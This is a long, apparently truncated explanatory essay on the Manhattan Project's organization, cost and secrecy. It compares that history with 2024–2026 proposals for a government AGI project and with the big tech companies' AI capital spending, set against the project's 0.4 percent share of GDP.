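# Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the scale of private AI spending

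## The wartime Manhattan Project: organization, cost and secrecy

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It successfully tested a bomb about two and a half years after President Roosevelt gave final approval, and no other country came close. People therefore cite it when they want a government to build something difficult quickly. In November 2024 a congressional commission cited it as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains.

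The organizations nearest to AGI are frontier labs, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Their main expense is compute, or computing power, which comes from specialized chips in very large data centers. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. In 1940, atomic energy had no comparable companies, and the physicists studying it worked in universities with very little money.

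### How the Army came to run a physics project

The US government became involved slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn that Germany might be pursuing uranium bombs. The government's first outlay, $6,000, followed in February 1940 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Officials took the idea more seriously after a British report of July 1941 estimated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in roughly two years.

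The problem was getting the ten kilograms. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so chemical processes can't separate it. One laboratory instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), but in 1941 nobody had a working reactor.

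Either way, the project needed factories, so in 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over. The Army had experience with both construction and secrecy. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose earlier projects included the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. From then on, according to Gosling, the scientists "played a supporting role" in a construction project.

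In May 1942 the program's scientific leaders had no clear favorite among four methods of producing fissile material, so they recommended pursuing all four. Six months later the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and took the other three to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted for the plutonium work, thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. On December 1, 1942, Groves told it to begin design and construction anyway, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

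Companies built and ran the big plants under contract. OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, lists executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide as the project's business side. The Chicago scientists did not like handing their reactor to a private firm, but Groves wanted an organization experienced in building at scale. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts worked there under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer while the Army supplied and guarded them.

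### Cost and workforce

The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Spending in its peak year was about 0.4 percent of US GDP. These figures come from a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

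The two totals cover different periods, since the estimate ran only to 1944. The monthly accounts in the official history allow a fairer comparison. A reader reproduced them in a comment under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). By the end of 1944 the Army had spent $1.3 billion, almost nine times the estimate, including $939 million in 1944. Bush had already raised the estimate to $500 million in his December 1942 report to Roosevelt, but that was still far too low.

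Most of the money went into making the fuel. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium-235) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
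| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

One plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by repeatedly forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Los Alamos and all the research and development together made up less than 8 percent of the project's total cost. The popular picture of physicists in the desert therefore leaves out most of the spending. AI is similar in this respect, because most of the money goes to data centers and chips.

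Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found in a postwar personnel report that employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, up from almost nothing in late 1942. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and labor force to those of the American automobile industry.

The peak figure also understates how many people worked on the project. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month, mostly because workers quit, and the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, by Wellerstein's estimate, and few of them knew what they were working on.

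### How the secrecy worked

The Manhattan District's basic security method was to compartmentalize information. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives the District's two rules, which applied regardless of rank: people could receive classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. The Army applied these rules well beyond the laboratories. Managers divided plant blueprints so that no one saw too much of the whole, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and split orders for raw materials among several firms.

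Even laboratories within the project needed a detailed agreement to share information with each other. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory settled what Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange, which named people could exchange it, and by what route. The agreement excluded some information about production reactors, weapons and schedules.

It is hard to say how much compartmentalization slowed the work. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the Einstein letter, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the recognition that uranium-235 was a practical bomb material, and that the country could have had it eighteen months earlier. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month over the policy. But Groves thought compartments made people more efficient because they stuck to their own work. Both sides had a stake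 in the answer. The best witness may be James Franck, a physicist who was not fond of the system but conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting. He also said that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

Groves was willing to relax security rules for people the project needed. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered him cleared the next month anyway, arguing that he was "absolutely essential to the project".

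The District's censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and the government asked editors not to print anything about atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium. Information still got out. The project's own security history counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed much of the bomb's technical detail to the Soviet Union, and project security learned of the espionage at Los Alamos only after the war.

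The War Department also had to hide the project's funding, and at first it drew on the general budget of the Corps of Engineers. That became impractical when project leaders forecast that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, so Roosevelt had his officials brief the leaders of Congress. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall told three House leaders what the project was, what it would cost and how destructive the weapon was likely to be. Four senators received a similar briefing in June.

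A small group of congressional leaders knew a good deal about the project and kept it from nearly everyone else. The Congressional Research Service, following Groves and later writers, says the leaders gave the project a "blank check" while knowing nothing about it, but the National Counterintelligence Center's detailed account of the two meetings makes that hard to believe.

The 1944 military spending bill included $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production", according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found no one who asked about the money.

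A few members of Congress pressed for information. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described the situation that February, when he was the War Department's second-ranking civilian. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several questions. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who had heard rumors of waste, wanted details and a visit to the Tennessee site. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. Engel finally toured Oak Ridge in May 1945 with four other members of the Appropriations Committee, after most of the money had been spent.

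Gosling argues that secrecy, despite its drawbacks, helped the project's managers because it let them make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. That seems right, and it helps explain how the project survived a cost overrun that would normally have led to hearings. It also means that the project's speed depended partly on a wartime Congress that was willing not to ask questions about it.

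### Three conditions, and whether AGI meets them

The Congressional Research Service wrote its report because politicians in the 2000s were calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. It compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with federal energy research since the oil shocks of the 1970s. Energy research had received far more money than the Manhattan Project, $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, but most observers thought it the least successful of the three. The report also considered three conditions that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had met: policymakers perceived a threat, the program had one clear goal, and the government was the customer for the result. Three programs are weak evidence for a general rule, but a larger budget cannot supply these conditions.

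AGI comes closest to meeting the condition about threat. In 1942 fear of a German bomb motivated the project, although Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, and the Allies did not find this out until 1944. Many people in Washington now have a comparable fear of China, and the commission that made the 2024 recommendation exists to study China. But the bomb project had the benefit of public support for a war already in progress. Also, many people who worry about AGI fear the technology itself, whoever builds it, and that is a reason to go slower.

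The goal of an AGI project is much less clear than the goal of building the bomb was. A test could show whether a bomb worked, and by late 1941 physicists could roughly estimate how much uranium it would take (the American estimate was between two and 100 kilograms). AGI has no comparable test, and there is no agreed calculation of the compute it needs. A model can surpass the best people in mathematics while trailing ordinary people at some other task, and informed observers will then disagree about whether the project is finished. The commission's definition makes completion even harder to judge because it says AGI would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

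A government could get around this by giving managers a narrower target, such as a system that can do the work of an AI researcher unaided, although they might reach it and still not have what the commission described. The bomb was also hard to build. DuPont doubted the schedule, and the project built its plants before the research was done, but everyone involved knew what would count as success.

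The third condition does not currently hold for AI. Only governments wanted an atomic bomb in the 1940s, so its unit cost and commercial appeal hardly mattered. The Congressional Research Service points out that energy was different, because private buyers would decide whether a new technology succeeded, and public funding drew complaints that officials were picking winners. AI is more like energy, since frontier labs already sell their models to businesses and the public and build new ones largely in the hope of selling more. A government could still make itself the only customer for the most capable model by classifying it or buying exclusive rights. But it would then have to tell the lab what happens to its existing customers, a problem Groves did not face with DuPont, which had no plutonium business to give up.

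## What the proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project ask for

"AGI Manhattan Project" refers to two quite different plans, which appeared five months apart in 2024. Under one, Congress would give American AI companies long-term contracts and priority access to scarce supplies, and the companies would continue developing AI. Under the other, the companies' best researchers would move to a secure site and the national security agencies would take charge. It is easy to defend one plan with reasons that support only the other.

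### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders choose its 12 members, who send Congress a report every year. Congress does not have to follow their recommendations.

On November 19, 2024, the USCC's 12 commissioners submitted their *2024 Report to Congress*, which they had approved unanimously. They picked out ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. In the first, they urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they listed two specific actions under it.

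One proposal was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the money to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to paying a company for several years, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data center.

The other action was to have the secretary of defense give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest US defense priority rating, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. A project with the rating could get chips and electrical transformers before other customers. The Commission did not specify which items it meant, and the AI "ecosystem" could include nearly anything in a data center.

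The recommendation does not specify a budget, lead agency, deadline or director. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* also noted the lack of any funding plan. The commissioners were more specific in other top-ten recommendations. They proposed a task force on export controls that would report to the national security advisor and have its own budget and staff, and they wanted the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them.

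The recommendation also contains nothing about a government laboratory, a merger of the companies or secrecy. Private firms would do the work with public money and priority access to supplies. Some press coverage focused on the name, which suggests a different arrangement. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the panel's model was the "secret World War II-era crash project" to build the bomb. That is a fair description of the original project, but it could easily lead readers to think that the Commission wanted a secret program.

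The Commission wanted the government more directly involved in quantum technology than in AI. It was satisfied with the government being a customer for AGI, but in the same report it recommended that the government "vertically integrate" in developing and commercializing quantum technology, alone or with allies. That would mean taking part at several stages between the research and the final product.

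It is less clear what the government would get. "Acquiring" a capability suggests an endpoint at which the government owns or controls a system it did not have before. But the contracting clause gives the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which the country could arguably achieve without the government owning anything, as long as American companies stayed ahead of Chinese ones.

### What the commissioners said they meant

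Two of the commissioners explained the proposal to Axios in February 2025. The idea had come from Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer. Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also worked through contracts with industry.

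Companies ran the Manhattan Project's big plants, but Groves decided what the plants would make and when construction would start, and the Army took everything they produced. If Congress gave AI companies long contracts and left their plans alone, it would copy how the project bought things but not how the Army managed it.

Axios also asked whether AGI might be dangerous because people could lose control of it. Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" but said he would rather the United States government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addresses who should have AGI but not whether anyone could control it, and a country that builds AGI first gains little if it can't control it. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, was not worried about the lack of regulation at that point, but was more worried about the United States being "complacent and asleep at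 the switch" while China surged ahead.

### The evidence behind the recommendation

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, contains the supporting material. The Commission opens the chapter with the general case for racing, arguing that some technologies reward first movers and that the country that leads in them will tip the balance of power and collect the economic benefits for decades.

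For AI in particular, the Commission found that the United States was ahead in most of what matters:

- **Chips.** Nvidia and AMD, both American, dominated the design of advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all of them. The Commission cited an August 2024 estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
- **Compute.** The United States led in total computing power and in cloud services, although Chinese customers could rent some of that power from data centers outside China.
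- **Models.** American models were the best in the world.
- **Data.** Each country had some advantages.

The chapter puts state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014, and possibly close to $200 billion counting a new fund. Huawei said its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models. But the A100 dated from 2020, and outside analysts thought the Huawei chip's improvement was smaller than advertised. The Commission described China as having "mixed success".

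None of this is evidence that China had an AGI project, as the journalist Garrison Lovely argued on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that its target was an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, which looks like ordinary industrial policy. He compared the Commission's case to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have only four.

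Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references in the report's technology chapter to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. That error doesn't matter much, because someone can confuse the names of chatbots and still be right about how important AGI would be. His complaint about the Commission's two-part definition of AGI is more serious. The first part requires a system to be "as good as" people, and the second requires it to surpass the sharpest minds. A system that only equaled the best people in every domain would meet the first part but not the second. Congress would be paying for one kind of system or the other, and they could be years apart.

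Kuiken in effect answers the charge of thin evidence by saying that waiting for evidence would be a mistake. He told Axios that when he first proposed the idea, he said to his colleagues that they should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His point had some force because the interview took place shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American observers with a strong reasoning model. His concern also resembles the American fear of a German atomic bomb in 1942.

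This is an argument for some insurance, but it would be equally strong whatever China was doing, so it doesn't help decide how much to buy. Racing also carries a risk that ordinary insurance doesn't, because Chinese leaders who had no AGI project might start one in response to the American announcement. Lovely seems to be right that the Commission had not shown that China was racing toward AGI. It had shown that China was a strong rival with a long record of state technology programs and plenty of reason to join a race if one started.

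The chapter also contains evidence on whether state programs work, which the commissioners did not apply to their own proposal. China steers capital into favored industries through "guidance funds", which mix state and private money. The Commission quoted researchers who found that most of these funds fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, bad management and weak market discipline. But it also credited Chinese policy with a clear lead in batteries and electric vehicles. Success in those industries depends on building a lot of factories quickly, and data centers also have to be built quickly and in large numbers. Training the best model also takes research judgment, and the record of the guidance funds is more worrying for that part of the work.

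### What became of the recommendation

The USCC did not publicly repeat its call for an AGI project the following year. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* has 28 entries. The text of the eighth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, was available to Congress only in a classified annex, and none of the other 27 proposes an AGI project. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, host Jordan Schneider asked Kuiken, half in jest, whether the secret entry was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken told him to look at the annex. The Commission may have repeated the call there.

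The most similar public recommendation is a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. In it, the commissioners wrote down the kind of reasoning that Kuiken had given Axios for AGI. For this recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and was probably hiding its best work. Stating this openly is an improvement because readers can see that it is a presumption.

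The AI items on the 2025 list were mostly about denying things to China. The Commission wanted American companies to rent out their most advanced chips over the cloud instead of selling them, so that the United States could see who was using them and cut off their access. It also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, and it explicitly asked for a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate. That arrangement is much closer to how Oak Ridge and Hanford worked than anything the Commission had proposed for AGI.

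By the time the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* appeared on November 18, 2026, Schriver was chair and Kuiken was vice chair. If the idea had only needed well-placed friends, this was its year. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, counts 30 recommendations and describes the main ones on AI:

- American users in critical infrastructure, national security and other sensitive areas would need an independent safety assessment and a time-limited authorization to run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.
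- Companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need.
- A national data initiative would coordinate how the federal government manages its data, and people would have to opt in before companies could use their personal data.

Radio Free Asia mentions no AGI project, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations. The Commission still thought the United States was ahead. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Commission's finding that China's gap in computing power is "substantial", largely because of American export controls.

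In the ChinaTalk interview, commissioner Leland Miller still listed a Chinese breakthrough to AGI among possible "nightmare" scenarios. The USCC research paper *Two Loops*, from March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about a different kind of contest. It argues that open models need less computing power to use well, so Chinese factories can use them to collect industrial data that nobody else has, even without the best chips. If China gains its advantage this way, getting to AGI first would not be enough to stop it, and a crash program to train one very capable system would not address the problem in the factories.

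Kuiken told Schneider that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. Schneider agreed, but he had a simpler explanation for why the 2024 idea faded. He said government action had turned out to be unnecessary because a few trillion dollars of global capitalism had done the job. This is a pretty good objection to the Commission's version, which centered on public money for companies that were uncertain about future funding. By late 2025, investors were supplying that money. The objection doesn't weaken the case for the DX rating, because a company with plenty of cash can still wait years for an electrical transformer.

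### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the other plan in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that private money would arrive and concluded that the government would step in anyway. The chapter "The Project" is a forecast as well as a proposal. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

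He expected Washington to be slow to act on AI and then to move fast. He said the government paid little attention to the atomic bomb for the first couple of years, and was similarly slow about Covid in early 2020 until events forced it to take extraordinary measures within weeks. With AI, companies would spend enormous sums on data centers, and their systems would begin to do the work of skilled professionals. At some point officials would realize that private firms were close to building the most important military technology in the world.

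Aschenbrenner thought the AI labs might join more or less voluntarily, and he did not expect soldiers to seize their offices. The arrangement could resemble the Defense Department's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. One possibility was a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the companies would build the huge data centers the work required. Congress would probably have to approve the money.

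His reasons depend on what comes after AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks that systems as good as human AI researchers would quickly automate AI research, and that the result within a year or so could be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. "No startup can handle superintelligence", he writes. He gives several grounds for that:

- **Military power.** A lead of even a few months in superintelligence might decide a war, because such systems could design new weapons and defeat existing defenses. No government would leave something like that to a company.
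- **Chain of command.** Somebody has to decide how to use it. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on elected officials, courts and an established military command than on a chief executive and a company board.
- **Security.** In 2024 he thought that the labs' defenses against Chinese spies were very poor, and that only the government could protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) against a determined state.
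- **Safety.** Companies racing each other can't afford to stop when something looks wrong. A single project with a comfortable lead could spend some of that lead on making its systems safe.
- **Diplomacy.** A government can offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their agreement not to race, and a company cannot credibly make that offer.

Aschenbrenner wants the Project mainly because he expects the jump from AGI to superintelligence to be fast and its military effects to be overwhelming. Little of his argument is about efficiency; he does not claim that civil servants are better at training models, and under his plan the same people would go on doing the research. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily, with several companies and countries staying within a year of each other, has much less reason to want the Project. They might still worry about espionage, but the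 government could help companies guard their models without taking over the work.

A government project would put the most powerful technology in history under the president's command. The usual checks on the president depend partly on people outside the executive branch knowing what it is doing, and in 1944 very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner argues that private control would be worse because a company's chief executive faces even fewer checks. That may be true of a company with no serious competitors, but it is less convincing while several labs compete, and his plan would deliberately end that competition.

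### Manhattan Projects for safety

In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond used the name for a different kind of project, calling in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". He wanted the government to bring together the leaders of the top labs to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety measures. He also wanted government-owned data centers, cut off from the internet, where experts from the companies could study dangerous capabilities without letting anything escape.

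Such a project aims to understand and control AI, so it would not have to beat anyone. It could come second in computing power and still be worthwhile, provided it had access to the most capable models. That makes it much easier to justify than a race, though it would still need the companies to cooperate.

### How much control each proposal gives the state

State control of an AGI project can be divided into three degrees. In a **state-funded** project, the government pays companies and leaves most decisions to them. In a **state-directed** project, it also sets their goals and priorities. In a **state-run** project, it owns or manages the work.

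Secrecy is separate from government control. In a **classified** project, government secrecy rules cover the methods, results and staff, so only people with security clearances can work on it. NASA ran the Apollo program largely in public, while private defense companies design classified aircraft for the government. A government could therefore fund private AGI work in secret or run its own AGI project in the open.

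| Proposal | Who would do the work | Degree of control | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Companies and laboratories under Army command | State-run | Yes |
| USCC, 2024 | AI, cloud and data center companies | State-funded, with priority for supplies | Not mentioned |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Labs and cloud companies in a joint venture with the government | State-directed, possibly state-run | Yes |
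| Hammond, 2023 | Company experts in government-owned data centers | State-run, for safety research | High security |

The Commission's place in the table is the least certain because contracts can be loose or strict. A contract that paid a lab to reach a particular capability by a particular date would make the program state-directed without any new law. The commissioners left the details, including this choice, to the executive branch.

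### The argument for a classified project

The strongest claim anyone makes for an AGI Manhattan Project is that a classified state project would get to AGI before everyone else and then stay ahead. For that to be true, four other things have to be true:

1. The state can gather more resources than any rival developer.
2. It can command those who hold them.
3. Secrecy gains more than it costs.
4. Rivals neither catch up with the project nor stop it.

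The premise about resources is that the state can gather more money, chips, electricity and researchers than anyone else. This was obviously true in the 1940s, because nobody else in the United States was trying to build a bomb on a similar scale. Now the state would have to outdo companies that already spend very large sums, or pool their resources. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power a pooled effort could bring together. The added computing power would also have to produce a model that is better by enough to matter.

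An AGI project would need control over chips and researchers as well as money. A few companies own the data centers that hold most of the best chips, and most of the best researchers can resign. The government has legal powers over supplies and contracts, but it can't compel researchers to produce good ideas. In 1942 the war persuaded many scientists to tolerate Army control. Without a similar sense of emergency, an AGI project would have to offer very good terms of employment.

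Secrecy could keep methods and model weights from rivals. It would also exclude researchers who can't get clearances, many of them foreign citizens, and make it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. A classified AGI project would face the same trade-off as the Manhattan Project, but with a workforce that is used to more freedom.

Finally, a rival might catch up through its own research, by stealing the project's work or by copying public ideas. It might also try to stop the project, through sabotage or a threat of force, if it believed that losing the race would leave it defenseless. The United States has to keep its lead long enough to do something useful with it.

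Aschenbrenner's version needs all four premises, which makes it much more demanding than the Commission's. The Commission's version involves no secrecy, so it doesn't need the premise about secrecy. It needs only a mild form of the premise about command, because willing companies would sign the contracts. It also doesn't need the state to outspend the companies, since public money would only have to speed them up.

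Requiring all four premises to hold is demanding. If someone is 80 percent sure of each premise and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. Without the premise about secrecy, it is about 51 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are not really independent. For instance, good secrecy makes it harder for rivals to catch up, so if a project gave up secrecy, its lead might shrink faster. A project could also fail on one premise and still do some good, say by protecting models that would otherwise have leaked.

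This argument leaves out another case for a state project. Someone could accept that a government effort would be slower than the companies and still want it because they think elected officials should control a technology this powerful. Aschenbrenner holds a similar view, and his points about the chain of command do not depend on speed. But he also wants the project to win, as did the Commission, which used the word "racing" in its first recommendation.

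## The Manhattan Project's share of GDP and private AI spending compared

In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US GDP. Four American companies expect their 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) to equal about 2.3 percent of GDP, almost six times the Manhattan Project's share. Other measures put the ratio anywhere from ten to fifty, and counting only AI spending inside the United States puts it at about three. The ratio matters because the case for a state project assumes that a government could gather more resources than the companies already have.

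### Where the 0.4 percent comes from

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) calculated the figure using the project's yearly spending from the official history and GDP from the White House budget office's historical tables. It also calculated that the project's share of annual federal spending peaked at 1.0 percent.

In a note, the CRS gives 1946 as the peak year, which is almost certainly a mistake. If the same sum was 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of outlays, then outlays were about 40 percent of GDP. The government spent at about that rate in 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 the war was over and outlays had fallen to roughly a quarter of GDP. A project that took 0.4 percent of GDP that year would have taken about 1.6 percent of outlays. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even 0.35 percent of GDP would imply outlays of about a third of GDP.

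The project's spending peaked in 1944, or possibly in the fiscal year from July 1944 to June 1945. Its accounts also rule out 1946, because the Army spent $939 million in 1944 and only about $900 million of the project's $2.2 billion remained for 1945 and 1946 together. In 1944 GDP was about $225 billion and federal outlays were about $91 billion, so the project took 0.42 percent of GDP and 1.03 percent of outlays. Both percentages match the CRS's figures after rounding.

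The wrong date doesn't affect the percentages, but the right one puts them in context. In 1944 the government was spending about 40 percent of GDP, mostly on the war, and the bomb accounted for about 1 percent of that spending. The project was huge, but the war budget could absorb it fairly easily.

### Why Apollo has two percentages

Apollo's peak share of GDP is sometimes given as 0.4 percent and sometimes as 0.8 percent. The CRS's 0.4 percent covers only the Moon program, which received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966. NASA also paid for satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics research. The whole agency received about 4.4 percent of federal outlays that year, twice Apollo's 2.2 percent, so its share of GDP was also about twice as large, or roughly 0.8 percent.

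The CRS report's figure for NASA's total funding in 1966 doesn't fit this explanation. The report gives $4.5 billion, which would be only 0.6 percent of GDP, but NASA spent about $5.9 billion that year. The lower figure probably covers only research and development, not construction and staff.

Apollo's peak of 0.4 percent of GDP is the better figure to compare with the Manhattan Project, because it also covers a single program. By this measure, the two programs took about the same share of GDP at their peaks. But Apollo lasted much longer, and over its 14 years it cost more than four times as much after inflation. Using the figure for all of NASA as Apollo's would halve the ratio of AI spending to Apollo spending.

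### What four companies are spending

The four companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta. They are called hyperscalers because they build very large data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of theirs to other businesses, while Meta builds mainly for its own use. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025. In February 2026, they expected to spend around $650 billion that year.

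They have since raised that forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected what each company had told investors by the end of October:

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January (billions) | Made in July | Made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 | $220 | $220 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 | $195–205 | $195–205 |
| Meta | $115–135 | $130–145 | $135–145 |
| Microsoft | $140 or more (estimate) | $175 | $170 |
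| Total | $640 or more | $720–745 | $720–740 |

Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its forecast between July and October. Its chief financial officer, quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), blamed other firms for delivering capacity late and said demand still exceeded supply. Meta raised the bottom of its range, as *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also reports. In early November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

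The companies will probably reach these totals. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would take them to about $725 billion. The calculations below use $730 billion, the midpoint of the October range.

The 2025 total is slightly uncertain. Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, gives $370 billion for the same four companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses company filings and gives $360 billion for the four, or $381 billion with Oracle. But its Microsoft figure is for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, which includes the second half of 2024. Companies also differ in how they count leased equipment. None of these differences changes the total by more than a few percent.

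### Forecasts for 2027

None of the four companies had given a figure for its 2027 spending by the end of October, but they expected it to rise. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the AI market slows.

Other forecasts are higher mainly because they cover more companies. In June Wachter and Wachter estimated $1.09 trillion for their five companies, of which about $985 billion came from the four hyperscalers. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut, expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion. The market researcher TrendForce forecast more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But four of the nine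 companies TrendForce counts are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), so its total doesn't measure what American companies spend.

A trillion dollars would be about 3.1 percent of projected US GDP in 2027, nearly eight times the Manhattan Project's share. The project peaked within about two years of getting its own Army command, while AI spending may not have peaked yet.

Whether AI spending keeps growing depends partly on investors. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they had to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere. Alphabet's share price fell almost 13 percent the day after it reported its results. Chittum attributes the fall to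 disappointing earnings and worries about the company's search business as well as to spending.

The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem, because nobody expected it to earn money. A state AGI project could also keep building through a stock market slump, as long as Congress kept funding it. This is an advantage for a government, even though the companies are currently spending much more.

### Four ways to calculate the ratio

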